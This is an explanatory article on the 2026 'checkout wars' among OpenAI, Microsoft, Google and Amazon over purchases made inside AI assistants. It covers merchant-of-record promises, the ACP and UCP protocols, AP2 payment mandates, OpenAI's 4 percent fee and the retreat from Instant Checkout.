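# The January 2026 "checkout wars": who controls purchases made through AI agents

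## What was announced in January 2026

The "checkout wars" are a contest among technology companies and retailers over purchases that people make through artificial intelligence (AI). Early AI chatbots gave shoppers advice and perhaps some links, but people then bought the product on a store's website. Between September 2025 and January 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google each announced in-chat checkout, which lets people pay for a product inside the company's chatbot (ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, respectively). All three told retailers that the store would remain the legal seller. Amazon stayed out of these arrangements. It kept its own store and built a shopping agent, which is AI software that carries out all or part of a purchase for a shopper, to buy goods from other companies' sites.

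Retailers care where a purchase happens because the company that runs the shopping interface can decide which products a shopper sees and learn what the shopper looked at. Axios' *Microsoft turns Copilot chats into a checkout lane* raised the concern that stores would lose their direct relationships with customers and that companies such as Microsoft would gain leverage over the stores.

### The steps of an online purchase

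The sample order on the website of the Universal Commerce Protocol, the standard Google announced in January, is a $265 carry-on suitcase from the luggage brand Monos. A shopper goes through six steps: she finds the suitcase, chooses it over others, puts it in a cart, pays, receives it, and may return it. The buyer in the sample returns it because it is defective.

On its own site Monos controls almost all of this. It decides which suitcases appear first, how the page describes them and what else to suggest once one is in the cart. It runs the payment page, arranges delivery and sets the terms for returns. It can also see which products visitors open and which they abandon. De Liu, a professor at the University of Minnesota, said in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Twin Cities small business owners say Amazon’s AI lists their products* (2026) that small retailers learn how customers behave from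 visits to their sites. A store has the least control over finding. Many shoppers arrive from a search engine, so Google had a large part in that step long before anyone could buy inside a chatbot.

In-chat checkout moves more of the purchase away from the store's site.

| Step | On the store's own site | With in-chat checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Often a search engine, then the store | The assistant |
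| Choosing | The store orders and describes its products | The assistant picks from the products of many stores |
| Filling the cart | The store, which can suggest extras | The assistant's screen, sometimes with offers from the store |
| Paying | The store's payment page | The assistant passes on the payment details and the store takes the payment |
| Delivery | The store | The store |
| Returns | The store | The store |

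The merchant of record is the business that is legally the seller and is responsible for payment, tax, refunds and disputes. The payments company Stripe defines it in *Determine and configure the merchant of record (MoR)* as "the entity that the customer understands they’re buying from." To identify it, Stripe tells businesses to check whose brand is on the storefront and the receipt, whose name appears on the card statement, who owns the goods, and who is liable if the customer disputes the charge. If Monos is the merchant of record for the suitcase, it collects the sales tax, passes it to the state, and refunds the buyer if the suitcase is defective.

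The merchant of record is usually also the seller of record. A company that sells from its own website normally holds both roles, but on a marketplace two businesses can hold them separately. Stripe's *Merchant of record vs. seller of record* gives the example of Amazon, which in some arrangements takes the payment as merchant of record while an outside vendor remains seller of record and has to supply the goods.

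Being the merchant of record makes a store responsible for the payment and the duties that come with it, but doesn't give it a say in which products an assistant shows first. Axios described this division in Copilot, where the retailer is the merchant of record and Microsoft controls the interface.

The assistant's operator needs data from Monos to show the suitcase at the right price. Stores supply this data through a product feed, which is a file or data connection. OpenAI's *Get Started*, a guide for merchants, lists titles, descriptions, images, price and availability among the feed's contents, and recommends that stores upload the whole catalog once a day and send changes as they happen. If Monos sells its last carry-on at noon and the feed still shows it in stock, a shopper may try to order a suitcase that Monos can't ship.

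The order has to travel between two companies' computers. A commerce protocol is a published set of rules for that exchange, covering product, order and payment data. Without one, each store has to build a separate connection to each assistant. *Under the Hood*, by the Google engineers Handa and Gupta (2026), calls this an "N x N integration bottleneck." Ten assistants and a thousand stores would need ten thousand connections. If they all follow one protocol, each company builds to it once. The two protocols that matter for the events of January 2026 are the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP).

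Monos also has to be paid without the shopper's card number passing through the chat to the store. A payment token stands in for the card details. In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent creates a token for one seller, with an expiry time and a maximum amount that matches the order total, and can revoke it. A token for the suitcase would work at Monos for a short time, for the price of that order. A thief who copied it could not spend it at another store.

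### From Instant Checkout to the trade show

Retail TouchPoints' *Why Shopping has Become the Biggest Battlefield* (2026) traces the current wave of shopping inside AI assistants to November 2024, when the AI search company Perplexity introduced a feature called Shop Like a Pro. OpenAI followed with Instant Checkout on September 29, 2025, when more than 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT.

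According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the first version let users in the United States buy only one item at a time, and only from American sellers on Etsy, a marketplace best known for handmade goods. More than a million merchants on Shopify, whose software runs online stores, were to follow "soon." Sellers would pay OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI and Stripe published ACP the same day so that other merchants and developers could start building connections.

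Walmart joined within weeks and planned to offer everything but fresh food through Instant Checkout, according to Forrester's *A Holiday Season Gift-Wrapped In Agentic Commerce*. In November Google introduced its own "agentic checkout" feature, which PPC Land counts among the forerunners of Microsoft's launch. That month Amazon sued Perplexity to stop its AI browser from making purchases on Amazon's marketplace. By early January several of OpenAI's best-known partners still had nothing for sale in ChatGPT, according to The Information, as cited by Axios.

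Microsoft announced Copilot Checkout on Thursday, January 8, 2026, three days before the National Retail Federation (NRF) opened its annual trade show in New York. The service began rolling out in the United States on Copilot's website, with Urban Outfitters, Anthropologie, Ashley Furniture and Etsy sellers as the launch stores. PayPal, Shopify and Stripe connected it to merchants. Most stores had to apply, but Microsoft's *Conversations that Convert* (2026) states that Shopify merchants would be enrolled automatically unless they opted out.

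On Sunday, January 11, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke at the show for the first time, giving a keynote. The show drew nearly 40,000 people, according to PwC's *NRF 2026* (2026). Retail TouchPoints saw Pichai's appearance as a change in Google's position. In 2021, Google executives were still telling retailers that the company was not a marketplace and mostly wanted to send shoppers to sellers' sites. Pichai introduced UCP, an open standard covering the whole purchase process, which Google had developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. More than 20 other companies endorsed it, including Stripe, which had co-written OpenAI's protocol.

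Developers could use UCP that day, but shoppers could not yet buy anything with it. Srinivasan (2026) wrote in *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* that the protocol would "soon" power a checkout feature in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. Pichai's example was also a Monos suitcase. The store could offer the shopper a new-member price or suggest packing cubes, and she would pay with Google Pay without leaving the conversation.

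The three companies made retailers almost the same promise:

- OpenAI wrote that ACP would "keep merchants in control of the customer relationship as the merchant of record."
- Microsoft told stores: "You own the transaction, the customer data, and the relationship."
- In Google's case, Pichai (2026), in *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail*, said that "the retailer remains the merchant of record."

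Srinivasan's post of the same day uses "seller of record" instead, which means the same thing for a store selling its own goods. The promises differ more on data. Microsoft's wording gives the store the customer data outright. OpenAI said the merchant would receive only the information it needed to complete the order, and presented this limit as a protection for the shopper. On those terms, a store that sells through ChatGPT learns who bought the suitcase and where to send it, but not which other suitcases the buyer considered, as it might have on its own site.

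### Amazon and the shops that had not signed up

While Google and Microsoft courted retailers in New York, Amazon was answering complaints from some of the smallest retailers. In April 2025 it had begun testing Buy for Me, a feature of its shopping app that shows products from other companies' websites and orders them from those sites when a customer asks. Amazon wrote at the launch that brands could choose whether to participate. GeekWire reported that the number of products available through the feature had grown from 65,000 to more than 500,000 by November.

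Many owners found out from their order lists. Angie Chua runs Bobo Design Studio, a stationery brand in Palm Springs, California, and had avoided Amazon since founding it in 2016. In late December she noticed orders from addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon," many of them for goods she had discontinued or run out of. She posted a video about it on December 28. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026), published on January 6, included her account and those of other owners who had not agreed to the listings. One of them, Amanda Stewart of the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids, had found her catalog of 4,000 products on Amazon. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026), published the same day, described the case of Sarah Burzio, another stationery seller, who was glad of the extra customers until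 people began to complain about their orders.

Some listings were wrong. Amazon described a silver ring by the Minneapolis goldsmith Emily Johnson as gold, and listed one of Chua's stickers with a photograph of trousers. Chua collected 145 responses to a survey of brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent. The figure is evidence that the problem went well beyond a few shops, but it is a poor measure of what share of listed shops objected, because owners chose whether to respond. Amazon replied that it was still testing the program, that feedback had been positive, and that any business could leave by email.

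Buy for Me also shows the limits of promising retailers that they will remain the merchant of record. The order goes through the brand's own website, and the brand sends the confirmation and handles delivery and returns. Shops that did not want to be involved with Amazon therefore already had much of what Google and Microsoft offered retailers. Shoppers may not understand that they are buying from the brand, however. Amazon labels the listings as coming from other stores, but several merchants told Modern Retail that the listings look much like ordinary Amazon product pages.

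### Where the phrase comes from

The name "checkout wars" comes from *The Checkout Wars*, an article that the newsletter AI Central published in late January 2026. The article said Google and Microsoft had "positioned themselves as neutral infrastructure," meaning they would connect shoppers with stores and leave the selling to the stores. Google had itself used the word "neutral" for its protocol, which Handa and Gupta call "neutral and vendor agnostic."

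Amazon, by contrast, is a retailer with its own stock and its own search results, and Buy for Me places other shops' goods in those results. It was not among the companies behind UCP. "Everyone is forming partnerships with everyone else — everyone except Amazon," the e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told GeekWire. On an earlier earnings call, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said he expected to work with outside agents in time, but complained that they often displayed the wrong prices and delivery estimates.

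The newsletter presents this difference as a contest between partnership by consent, which it attributes to Google and Microsoft, and "extraction," which it attributes to Amazon. That framing simplifies the facts. Modern Retail's reporting supports the charge that Amazon listed shops without asking, but the newsletter also mentions briefly that Microsoft was enrolling Shopify merchants by default. Those merchants were in a better position than Chua because they had a period in which to refuse and a setting in their Shopify accounts to turn the feature off, but they had not signed themselves up.

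## Google's case: an open standard for every store and agent

Google's first argument for UCP is that a shared standard reduces the number of connections companies have to build. Linking 50 stores with 5 AI assistants takes 250 connections if every pair needs its own, but only 55 if each company builds one connection to a common protocol. Adding a sixth assistant would take 50 more connections without the protocol and one with it.

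That last comparison is the strongest part of the argument. A store that has to build a separate connection for each assistant will start with the largest ones and may never get to the rest, so a new assistant would have little to sell. Small stores have a similar problem, because an assistant's developers have little reason to build a connection to a shop with a few hundred orders a year. A shared standard makes both easy to include. Vanessa Lee, a vice president at Shopify, made a similar case in UCP's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe Join the Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026), saying AI could allow many new ways of shopping, "but only if there's a clear standard between retailers, businesses and applications."

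The arithmetic assumes that each store builds its own connections, and many don't. If all 50 stores used Shopify, Shopify could link them to the 5 assistants with 5 connections and no common protocol. A standard therefore matters most to retailers that run their own systems, and to anyone who doesn't want to depend on a company like Shopify. The saving also shrinks if there are two standards. If the 50 stores supported both UCP and OpenAI's ACP, and each assistant used only one, they would need 105 connections in total, which is still less than half of the 250 needed without a standard.

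### A suitcase order, step by step

To take orders through UCP, a store first publishes a profile, a machine-readable file at a fixed place on its website (`/.well-known/ucp`). Under the current UCP specification, released on August 25, 2026, the profile lists the protocol version the store uses, the address for requests, the payment methods it accepts, and its "capabilities," which are functions such as checkout or order tracking. Some capabilities extend others. For example, discounts and delivery options both extend checkout. The profile can also contain public keys, which an agent can use to check that a message came from the store.

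A company can add its own capabilities, such as a loyalty program, without anyone's approval. Each capability's name must begin with the company's web domain written backward, and the file that defines it must come from that domain, so a fraudster can't publish a capability under Monos' name. This rule proves who controls the definition, but not that the capability is safe or useful.

The agent also has a profile, and sends a link to it with every request. The April edition of UCP (2026) sets out in full how the store compares the two profiles. The store keeps the capabilities that appear in both, picks the newest version that both sides support, and drops any extension whose parent capability is missing. If Monos lists checkout, delivery options and discounts, and the agent lists checkout, delivery options and order tracking, they can arrange a purchase and its delivery, but the shopper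 can't use a discount code and the agent won't receive tracking updates. If they shared no version of checkout, delivery options would drop out too, and Monos could reply with a link to its own site.

Stores and agents don't have to register with each other beforehand. Any agent with a public profile can approach any store, which UCP's documentation calls "permissionless onboarding." Stores can add their own checks, such as a secret key, for agents they already know.

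To begin the purchase, the agent asks the store to create a checkout containing the suitcase. The store's computers work out the price, tax and delivery options and return them with a status. A simplified version of the reply looks like this:

```json
{
  "status": "ready_for_complete",
  "currency": "USD",
  "buyer": {"first_name": "Elisa", "last_name": "Beckett"},
  "line_items": [
    {"title": "Monos Carry-On Pro suitcase", "price": 26550, "quantity": 1}
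  ],
  "delivery": {"title": "Free Shipping", "amount": 0}
}
```

The price is in cents, so the suitcase costs $265.50. The status means the store has everything it needs and the agent can place the order. The full sample also contains the buyer's email and postal address, so the store learns who its customer is.

Often something is missing, and the store returns the status "incomplete" or "requires_escalation," with a message for each problem. UCP's *Checkout Capability* gives three examples. If a phone number is in the wrong format, the agent corrects it and sends an update. The shopper has to take over if they need to choose a delivery window and the store can't collect that choice through the protocol, or if the store wants extra verification for orders over $500. In both cases the store supplies a link, and the shopper finishes the purchase on the store's site. The agent should fix whatever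 it can first, so that the shopper has less to do.

Stores also have some control over what the assistant displays. A store can require the assistant to show a notice, such as an allergen declaration, beside the product and not hide it. An assistant that can't do this must send the shopper to the store. An agent can also pass on a shopper's claim to qualify for a special price, for example as a student. The store can provisionally take 10 percent off, but it must verify the claim before completing the order.

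The store lists the payment methods it accepts, such as Google Pay or Shopify's Shop Pay. The agent gets a payment token from the shopper's wallet and passes it to the store, which charges the token through its usual payment processor. Normally the shopper must confirm the order by hand on a trusted screen. An agent can complete an order without that step only if it and the store both support Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

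### How AP2 authorizes a payment

A payment token can limit how much an agent spends and where, but it isn't a record of what the shopper agreed to buy. If a shopper complains that she ordered a black suitcase and received a green one, the token won't settle the matter. AP2 adds signed evidence of the agreement. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* sets out the exchange:

1. The store adds a digital signature to the checkout, covering the items and the price.
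2. The agent verifies the signature before it shows the checkout to the shopper.
3. Once the shopper agrees, the agent sends the store two signed "mandates." The checkout mandate contains the whole checkout, including the store's signature. The payment mandate authorizes the payment.
4. The store confirms that the signature inside the checkout mandate is its own and that the items and totals still match. Its payment processor checks the payment mandate.

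If someone raised the price from $265.50 to $300 after the shopper agreed, the fourth step would fail. Once an order uses AP2, neither side can drop it, because the store must refuse the order if it arrives without a checkout mandate. A store or a card network can still check both mandates as evidence months later.

The strength of the evidence depends on who signs it. In one version, the shopper's digital wallet signs with a key tied to a credential from, for example, her bank. In the other, the company that runs the assistant signs on her behalf, and the store trusts that company to have obtained her consent. The rules require explicit consent through "trusted, deterministic channels," which should rule out letting an AI model guess her consent from the conversation, but a store can't tell from the signature whether the company followed that rule.

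Shoppers can also use AP2's *Checkout Mandate* to limit in advance which merchants an agent may use and which items it may buy. For example, a shopper could authorize an agent to buy one carry-on from Monos and nothing else. According to AP2's documentation, the agent writes the mandates but must get them signed through a "trusted surface" that is separate from its own reasoning about the task.

After the sale, the store sends updates to an address in the agent's profile. Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* requires the first update as soon as the store confirms the order. Under UCP's *Order Capability*, each update contains the whole order: what the buyer bought, when it should arrive, what has happened to the parcel, and any refunds. The store signs each update, and the agent has to check that the signer is the store that took the order, so that one store can't send false updates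 about another's sales. In the suitcase sample, the store promises delivery in two to three business days, a courier leaves the case at the front door, and the store refunds the price the next day.

### Google's own conditions

Everything described so far is open to any company that wants to build it, but Google decides which stores can sell through AI Mode and Gemini and which products they can sell there.

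Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account* lists what a store needs to take part. The store must have products approved for Google's free listings and an account in good standing with Merchant Center, the service stores use to send Google their product data. It must also provide a return policy and a customer contact. It must then mark each product it wants to sell through the checkout, since Google leaves out unmarked products by default.

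Google excludes subscriptions, used and refurbished goods, final-sale items, pre-orders, products that need an age check, and anything personalized. Monos could sell a standard carry-on this way, but not one with the buyer's initials on it. The protocol itself has fewer restrictions. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* reported that its August release added payment schedules with deposits and installments. Google still excludes goods if the merchant requires a payment plan.

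A store that meets the conditions has to give Google secret keys to its order system, pass a series of tests and accept a "UCP Program Addendum." Google's support staff then review the connection before it goes live, according to Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center*. A store therefore needs Google's approval to appear in Google's checkout, even though the protocol lets an unknown agent approach a store without asking permission.

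| | The protocol | Google's checkout in AI Mode and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Stores | Any store that publishes a profile | Selected stores that Google has reviewed |
| Goods | Whatever the store and the agent both support | Eligible goods that the store has marked |
| Payment | Any method that both sides support | Google Pay |
| Order of competing products | Outside the protocol | Google decides |
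| Account linking | Available | "Coming soon" |

Google also offers a lighter option, in which shoppers fill a cart on Google and pay on the store's own site. It takes less work to set up, but stores must opt products out rather than in. Once a store declares that it supports carts, Google includes all of its approved products except those the store marks for exclusion.

The "agentic checkout" that Google introduced in November 2025 differs from both options. Its agent goes to a merchant's website and buys there at the customer's direction, according to Google's help page, while with UCP the agent exchanges data directly with the store's order system. The help page still describes UCP checkout as available only to "selected merchants" and has a form for others to express interest.

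### Who can change the rules

Control over changes to UCP matters because changes cost money. The August release was the fourth in eight months and included changes that can break existing connections. A store may keep supporting an older version, but it still has to maintain its one connection after building it.

Google and Shopify are permanent members of the Governing Council that oversees the protocol. Stripe joined them on April 28, 2026, when the council was also creating two more elected seats, according to UCP's *Announcements* (2026). A separate Tech Council reviews proposed changes to the specification. Its founding members were Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair, but not Walmart, which had helped develop UCP.

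On April 24, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the Tech Council, which now has 16 seats. Two of the companies that had competing plans in January therefore have a say in Google's protocol. OpenAI is not on either council, nor is it among the 50 endorsers listed on UCP's website, which include Visa, Mastercard, Best Buy and Home Depot.

Amazon's decision to join attracted the most speculation. Shopifreaks' *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe Join The Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026) reported that people were asking whether Amazon would open its store to outside shopping agents. The announcement described all members as "driving its adoption," but it didn't commit Amazon to opening its store or give a date on which Amazon would accept an order through UCP. A council seat is valuable to Amazon even if it never accepts UCP orders, because it can influence rules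 that its competitors use.

Over the summer UCP added three more councils. The food council includes DoorDash and Uber Eats, the lodging council includes Marriott and Booking.com, and the payments council includes PayPal and Adyen. Google shares formal control of the protocol with Shopify and Stripe, but it is the only company with a seat on all five councils.

### From one store's cart to Google's cart

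UCP's functions expanded quickly. In March 2026, *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates* (Gupta, 2026) announced a catalog function and a cart that can hold several items from one store. The catalog function lets an agent look up current prices, stock and variants, so it no longer has to rely on a product feed that may be out of date.

Gupta also announced account linking, which lets shoppers connect their store accounts to an assistant and keep their member prices or free shipping. Search Engine Journal pointed out that account linking had already been in the specification since January. Stores can choose which of the three functions to support.

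In May, Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026) described Universal Cart, which holds goods from many retailers and works across Search, Gemini and other Google services. Universal Cart is a Google product, separate from the cart in the UCP protocol, which belongs to a single store. Google said shoppers would "soon" be able to try some of Universal Cart's checkout features with Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart and Wayfair, and with Shopify merchants such as Fenty and Steve Madden. Google also planned to put UCP checkout into advertisements, including Shopping ads on YouTube and its Direct Offers promotions.

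Universal Cart opened to shoppers in the United States on October 15. The cart tracks price drops on its items (Ganapathy, 2026, *An intelligent new shopping cart*). Shoppers can pay in the cart or move to the store's site, a transfer that Southern (2026, *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*) calls a "one-way handoff." Google planned to expand next to Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, but not the European Union (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*). By November 5, Google was extending direct checkout in AI Mode and the Gemini app to Canadian shoppers (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada*).

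The number of stores using UCP is less clear. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) put it at "just 26 sites" in September. That count can hardly include every store that supports the protocol through Shopify, because Shopify's storefronts advertise UCP support in their profiles, and the update to the August version required no changes to existing connections. Neither measure is a good guide to sales, because a store can publish a profile that lets agents place orders and receive none for months.

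### Whether an open protocol makes a neutral shop window

Handa and Gupta called UCP neutral, which is a largely fair description of the protocol. Competing assistants and payment processors can use it. The main objection concerns how assistants present stores to shoppers. UCP governs the exchange between an agent and one store, but the assistant ranks that store against others. A shopper who asks Gemini for a carry-on might see Monos first, fifth or not at all, however well Monos has built its connection.

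After Amazon and Microsoft joined the Tech Council, Huang (2026) wrote in *Google and Shopify's UCP Just Won Agentic Commerce* that the protocol war was over but the commerce war was not. On this view, agreement on a standard could strengthen Google's position, because making it easier for stores to connect lets Google offer more products in AI Mode and Gemini and gives shoppers less reason to leave. Search Engine Land likewise emphasized that the new "Buy" button moves the transaction onto Google's pages.

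The objection also applies to data. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) argued that Universal Cart would change where shoppers' data is held, especially when they abandon a cart. Stores use abandoned carts to decide who sees follow-up advertisements. If a shopper leaves a suitcase in Google's cart without starting a checkout, Google can see that she nearly bought it, but Monos may not. Stores will also depend on Google to learn how they perform in its assistants. In May, Google announced a tool for this that compares a brand's visibility in AI Mode and Gemini with that of similar brands.

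Google replies that retailers keep control of the sale. They remain the merchant of record, choose which functions to support, and can send shoppers to their own sites to pay. "Our role has always been to connect shoppers directly with businesses," Google wrote in May. In 2021 that mostly meant sending shoppers to sellers' websites, but in AI Mode a shopper can buy a Monos suitcase without visiting the company's website.

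A better reply is that an open protocol makes stores less dependent on Google. When another assistant adopts UCP, Monos can reuse most of the work it did for Gemini, so Google has to compete for Monos's products. How much this protects stores depends on whether other large assistants accept orders through UCP, and OpenAI has its own protocol.

Google's terms for leaving show that its reply is weakest on how it ranks and displays products. A store that doesn't want to take payment on Google can send shoppers to its own cart instead, but one that objects to how Google ranks or displays its products has no similar option within the program. It can remove the UCP add-on from its account, but it can then no longer show or sell products in what Google calls "agentic shopping experiences."

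## OpenAI's and Microsoft's case: paying inside the chat

Google based much of its case for UCP on the cost of connecting stores to assistants, while OpenAI and Microsoft focused on the shopper's experience. A shopper who has chosen a dress in a chat may give up if she has to open the store's website, find the dress again and type in her card number. If she pays in the chat, the store gets a sale it might have lost and is still the merchant of record.

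In Microsoft's example, a shopper hosting a dinner party compares three dresses in Copilot and picks one. Microsoft wrote that without Copilot Checkout, the same purchase would have taken a dozen browser tabs and might have ended in an abandoned cart. OpenAI told sellers that Instant Checkout would let them reach hundreds of millions of people.

The argument depends on store checkouts being troublesome enough to put people off. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at Forrester, disagreed in GeekWire's *Microsoft launches Copilot Checkout, joining the AI shopping race*: "E-commerce isn't a problem that needs to be fixed." Leigh McKenzie of the marketing software company Semrush said in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI's big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed* that people prefer checkouts they already trust, such as Apple Pay and Amazon's one-click ordering. Shoppers save little time by paying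 in a chat if the store already has their card on file. They would save more at a store they have never used, but there they also have the most reason to look around the website before paying.

Kathleen Mitford, a Microsoft vice president, told GeekWire that businesses had moved quickly from experimenting with AI to relying on it, and that she expected consumers to follow in time.

### How an order travels through ACP

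A store that wants to sell through OpenAI's protocol, ACP, first sends OpenAI a product feed. OpenAI accepts feeds only from approved partners and bars some goods, including alcohol, weapons and prescription drugs. The store must then pass the tests listed in *Agentic Commerce*, OpenAI's documentation for merchants. For example, it must show that it can handle a declined card, a sold-out item and a repeated request. If the connection fails just after a shopper pays, ChatGPT may send the order again, so each request carries a key that lets the store recognize a repeat and avoid charging the shopper twice.

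When a shopper taps "Buy," ChatGPT sends the store a request to open a checkout session, a running record of the order on the store's computers. The request includes the product's ID number and the quantity. The store replies with the price, the tax, the delivery options and any messages for the shopper, such as a health warning that California requires. If the shopper hasn't given an address, the store can't offer delivery and the order can't go ahead.

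OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* uses the example of a $3 item shipped to San Francisco. The cheaper delivery option is selected by default. If the shopper switches to express, ChatGPT reports the change to the store, which calculates a new total.

| | Standard (4–5 days) | Express (1–2 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Item | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Tax | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Delivery | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Total | $4.30 | $8.30 |

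ChatGPT doesn't calculate any of these amounts. The store has to return the whole cart each time something changes, so the shopper sees the store's current figures even if the product feed is out of date.

Once the shopper confirms, OpenAI asks the store's payment provider for a payment token limited to that purchase. Stripe supplied the first version, the Shared Payment Token. For the express order above, the store could not charge more than $8.30.

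OpenAI passes the token to the store, which runs its own fraud checks and decides whether to accept the order. If it accepts, it charges the token through its usual payment processor, which doesn't have to be Stripe. OpenAI advertised that a store already using Stripe could turn on these payments with as little as one line of code, but the store also needed a product feed and a working connection for checkout sessions.

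After the sale, the store tells ChatGPT when the order ships or when it issues a refund. As merchant of record, the store also handles chargebacks, payments that a bank reverses after a customer complains.

An ACP checkout session can have only one address and one delivery option, a limitation that matters for larger orders. A shopper who wants to send one book to herself and another to a friend needs two checkouts, and a store that ships from two warehouses has to combine its delivery charges into a single delivery option.

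### The 4 percent fee

In September 2025, OpenAI described its charge to sellers only as "a small fee." In January 2026, InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (2026) put the fee for Shopify stores at 4%, a figure then unconfirmed. Shopify confirmed it within days, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify confirms a 4% fee on sales made through ChatGPT* (2026), and Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce* reported that OpenAI had confirmed it to the firm. When Instant Checkout launched, Etsy had told its sellers they would pay no fee "at this time," according to Shopifreaks' *Everything We Know About OpenAI's launch of Instant Checkout in ChatGPT*.

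Stores paid the 4 percent on top of payment processing fees, for a total of about 7 percent on a typical Shopify plan. On a $265 suitcase, OpenAI would receive $10.60 and the store would pay about $18.50 in all. Stores that used an outside payment processor owed Shopify another 2 percent.

Stores could avoid OpenAI's fee by turning off checkout in ChatGPT. InternetRetailing reported that merchants could do this for each assistant separately, and that their products would still appear in its answers with links to their own sites. The fee therefore paid only for checkout inside the chat. If a store earned $100 on each suitcase before the fee, in-chat checkout would have to raise its sales from ChatGPT by about 12 percent to leave its profit unchanged. Rolfe's *Shopify introduces 4% Agentic Commerce fee* contrasted ChatGPT's additional charge with purchases through Google's and Microsoft's assistants.

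### Copilot Checkout and its three partners

Microsoft built Copilot Checkout on the connections that PayPal, Shopify and Stripe already had with stores. PayPal brings stores' products into Copilot through a service called store sync (PayPal, 2026). It also runs the payment page, where shoppers can use a PayPal account or pay by card as a guest. Its buyer and seller protections cover eligible purchases. The store's own system still checks the price and stock and sets the delivery charge, and the store ships the goods.

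Stripe offers a similar package, the Agentic Commerce Suite. A store connects its catalog once and chooses in its Stripe account which assistants may sell from it. In *The three biggest agentic commerce trends from NRF 2026*, Josebachvili and O'Beirne (2026) listed Etsy, Ashley Furniture and URBN (which owns Urban Outfitters and Anthropologie) among the retailers using it. They also promised that the suite would support both ACP and UCP through one setup.

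| Partner | What it supplies to Copilot Checkout | How a store joins |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal | Product listings, PayPal and card payments, guest checkout | The store applies |
| Shopify | Product catalog and the store's existing Shopify checkout | Automatically, unless the store opts out |
| Stripe | Catalog connection, checkout, payment tokens | The store applies |

Like Shopify merchants, Etsy sellers joined by default, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Etsy, Shopify Among Early Partners for Microsoft's Copilot Checkout*. GeekWire noted the similarity to Amazon's Buy for Me but considered Microsoft's program more closely tied to its partners.

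Automatic enrollment gives a small shop another place to sell without hiring a developer. Shopify also supplies details from the shop's own catalog, so Copilot is less likely to misdescribe a product, as Amazon did when it described a silver ring as gold. But an owner who misses the notice starts selling through a company she never chose, and she has to opt out if she wants to stop. Automatic enrollment also makes the number of participating merchants a poor measure of interest, because the count includes stores whose owners have never thought about Copilot.

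Microsoft introduced Brand Agents, AI assistants that stores put on their own websites, on the same day it launched Copilot Checkout. If a customer wants a present for her mother, the agent can ask a few questions, compare the store's products, answer queries about delivery or returns, and suggest other things to buy. The store tracks the results in Clarity, Microsoft's free tool for studying how visitors use a website. Brand Agents began with Shopify merchants, and in April 2026 Microsoft began extending them to WooCommerce, another widely used system for running online stores.

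Microsoft launched Brand Agents alongside its checkout, and they give retailers an alternative to it. Customers still shop by conversation, but on the store's own site, where the store decides what else to show them and can see what they considered. Brand Agents don't help new shoppers find the store, which Copilot is supposed to do.

### Why OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout

In early March 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling back Instant Checkout. OpenAI said the feature was "moving to Apps," meaning programs that retailers build to run inside ChatGPT. On March 24, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide." OpenAI would let stores use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products.

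A person familiar with the project explained more bluntly to The Information that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't buy them there, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*.

Shoppers also had few stores to buy from. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told an investor conference that about a dozen of its millions of merchants were selling through AI tools, and attributed the delay to the AI companies. A month earlier, Shopify had said the number was close to 30 and rising, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*. Both numbers were far below the million merchants that OpenAI had announced in September.

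The Decoder reported that OpenAI had to bring in active retailers one at a time and by February still had no system for collecting and paying state sales taxes. The lack of a tax system is surprising because ACP leaves sales tax to the store. US states generally require online marketplaces to collect the tax for their sellers, though, and OpenAI may have worried that a state would treat ChatGPT as one.

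Etsy's experience suggests that the shortage of stores wasn't the only cause of weak sales. Etsy had millions of items available in ChatGPT from the beginning and still saw few purchases, a spokesperson said in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026). ChatGPT did send useful numbers of visitors to Etsy's own site. Walmart's results were also disappointing, with shoppers far more likely to complete a purchase when they clicked through to its website. Forrester's March survey found that regular users of AI assistants used them least for buying.

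Unreliable product data made the experience worse. Forrester faulted assistants for showing out-of-stock items and exclusive products that stores had never meant to sell through them. This happened partly because a feed or a copy of a store's web pages shows what is on sale, but not how much stock the retailer wants to set aside for ChatGPT. McKenzie argued that keeping tens of millions of product listings current and consistent was a decade-long problem that Google had already solved with Merchant Center.

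Retailers also found it hard to prepare the data. URBN's chief information officer, Rob Frieman, said at the January trade show that the company had started with popular categories such as dresses and denim because it could not standardize its whole catalog at once.

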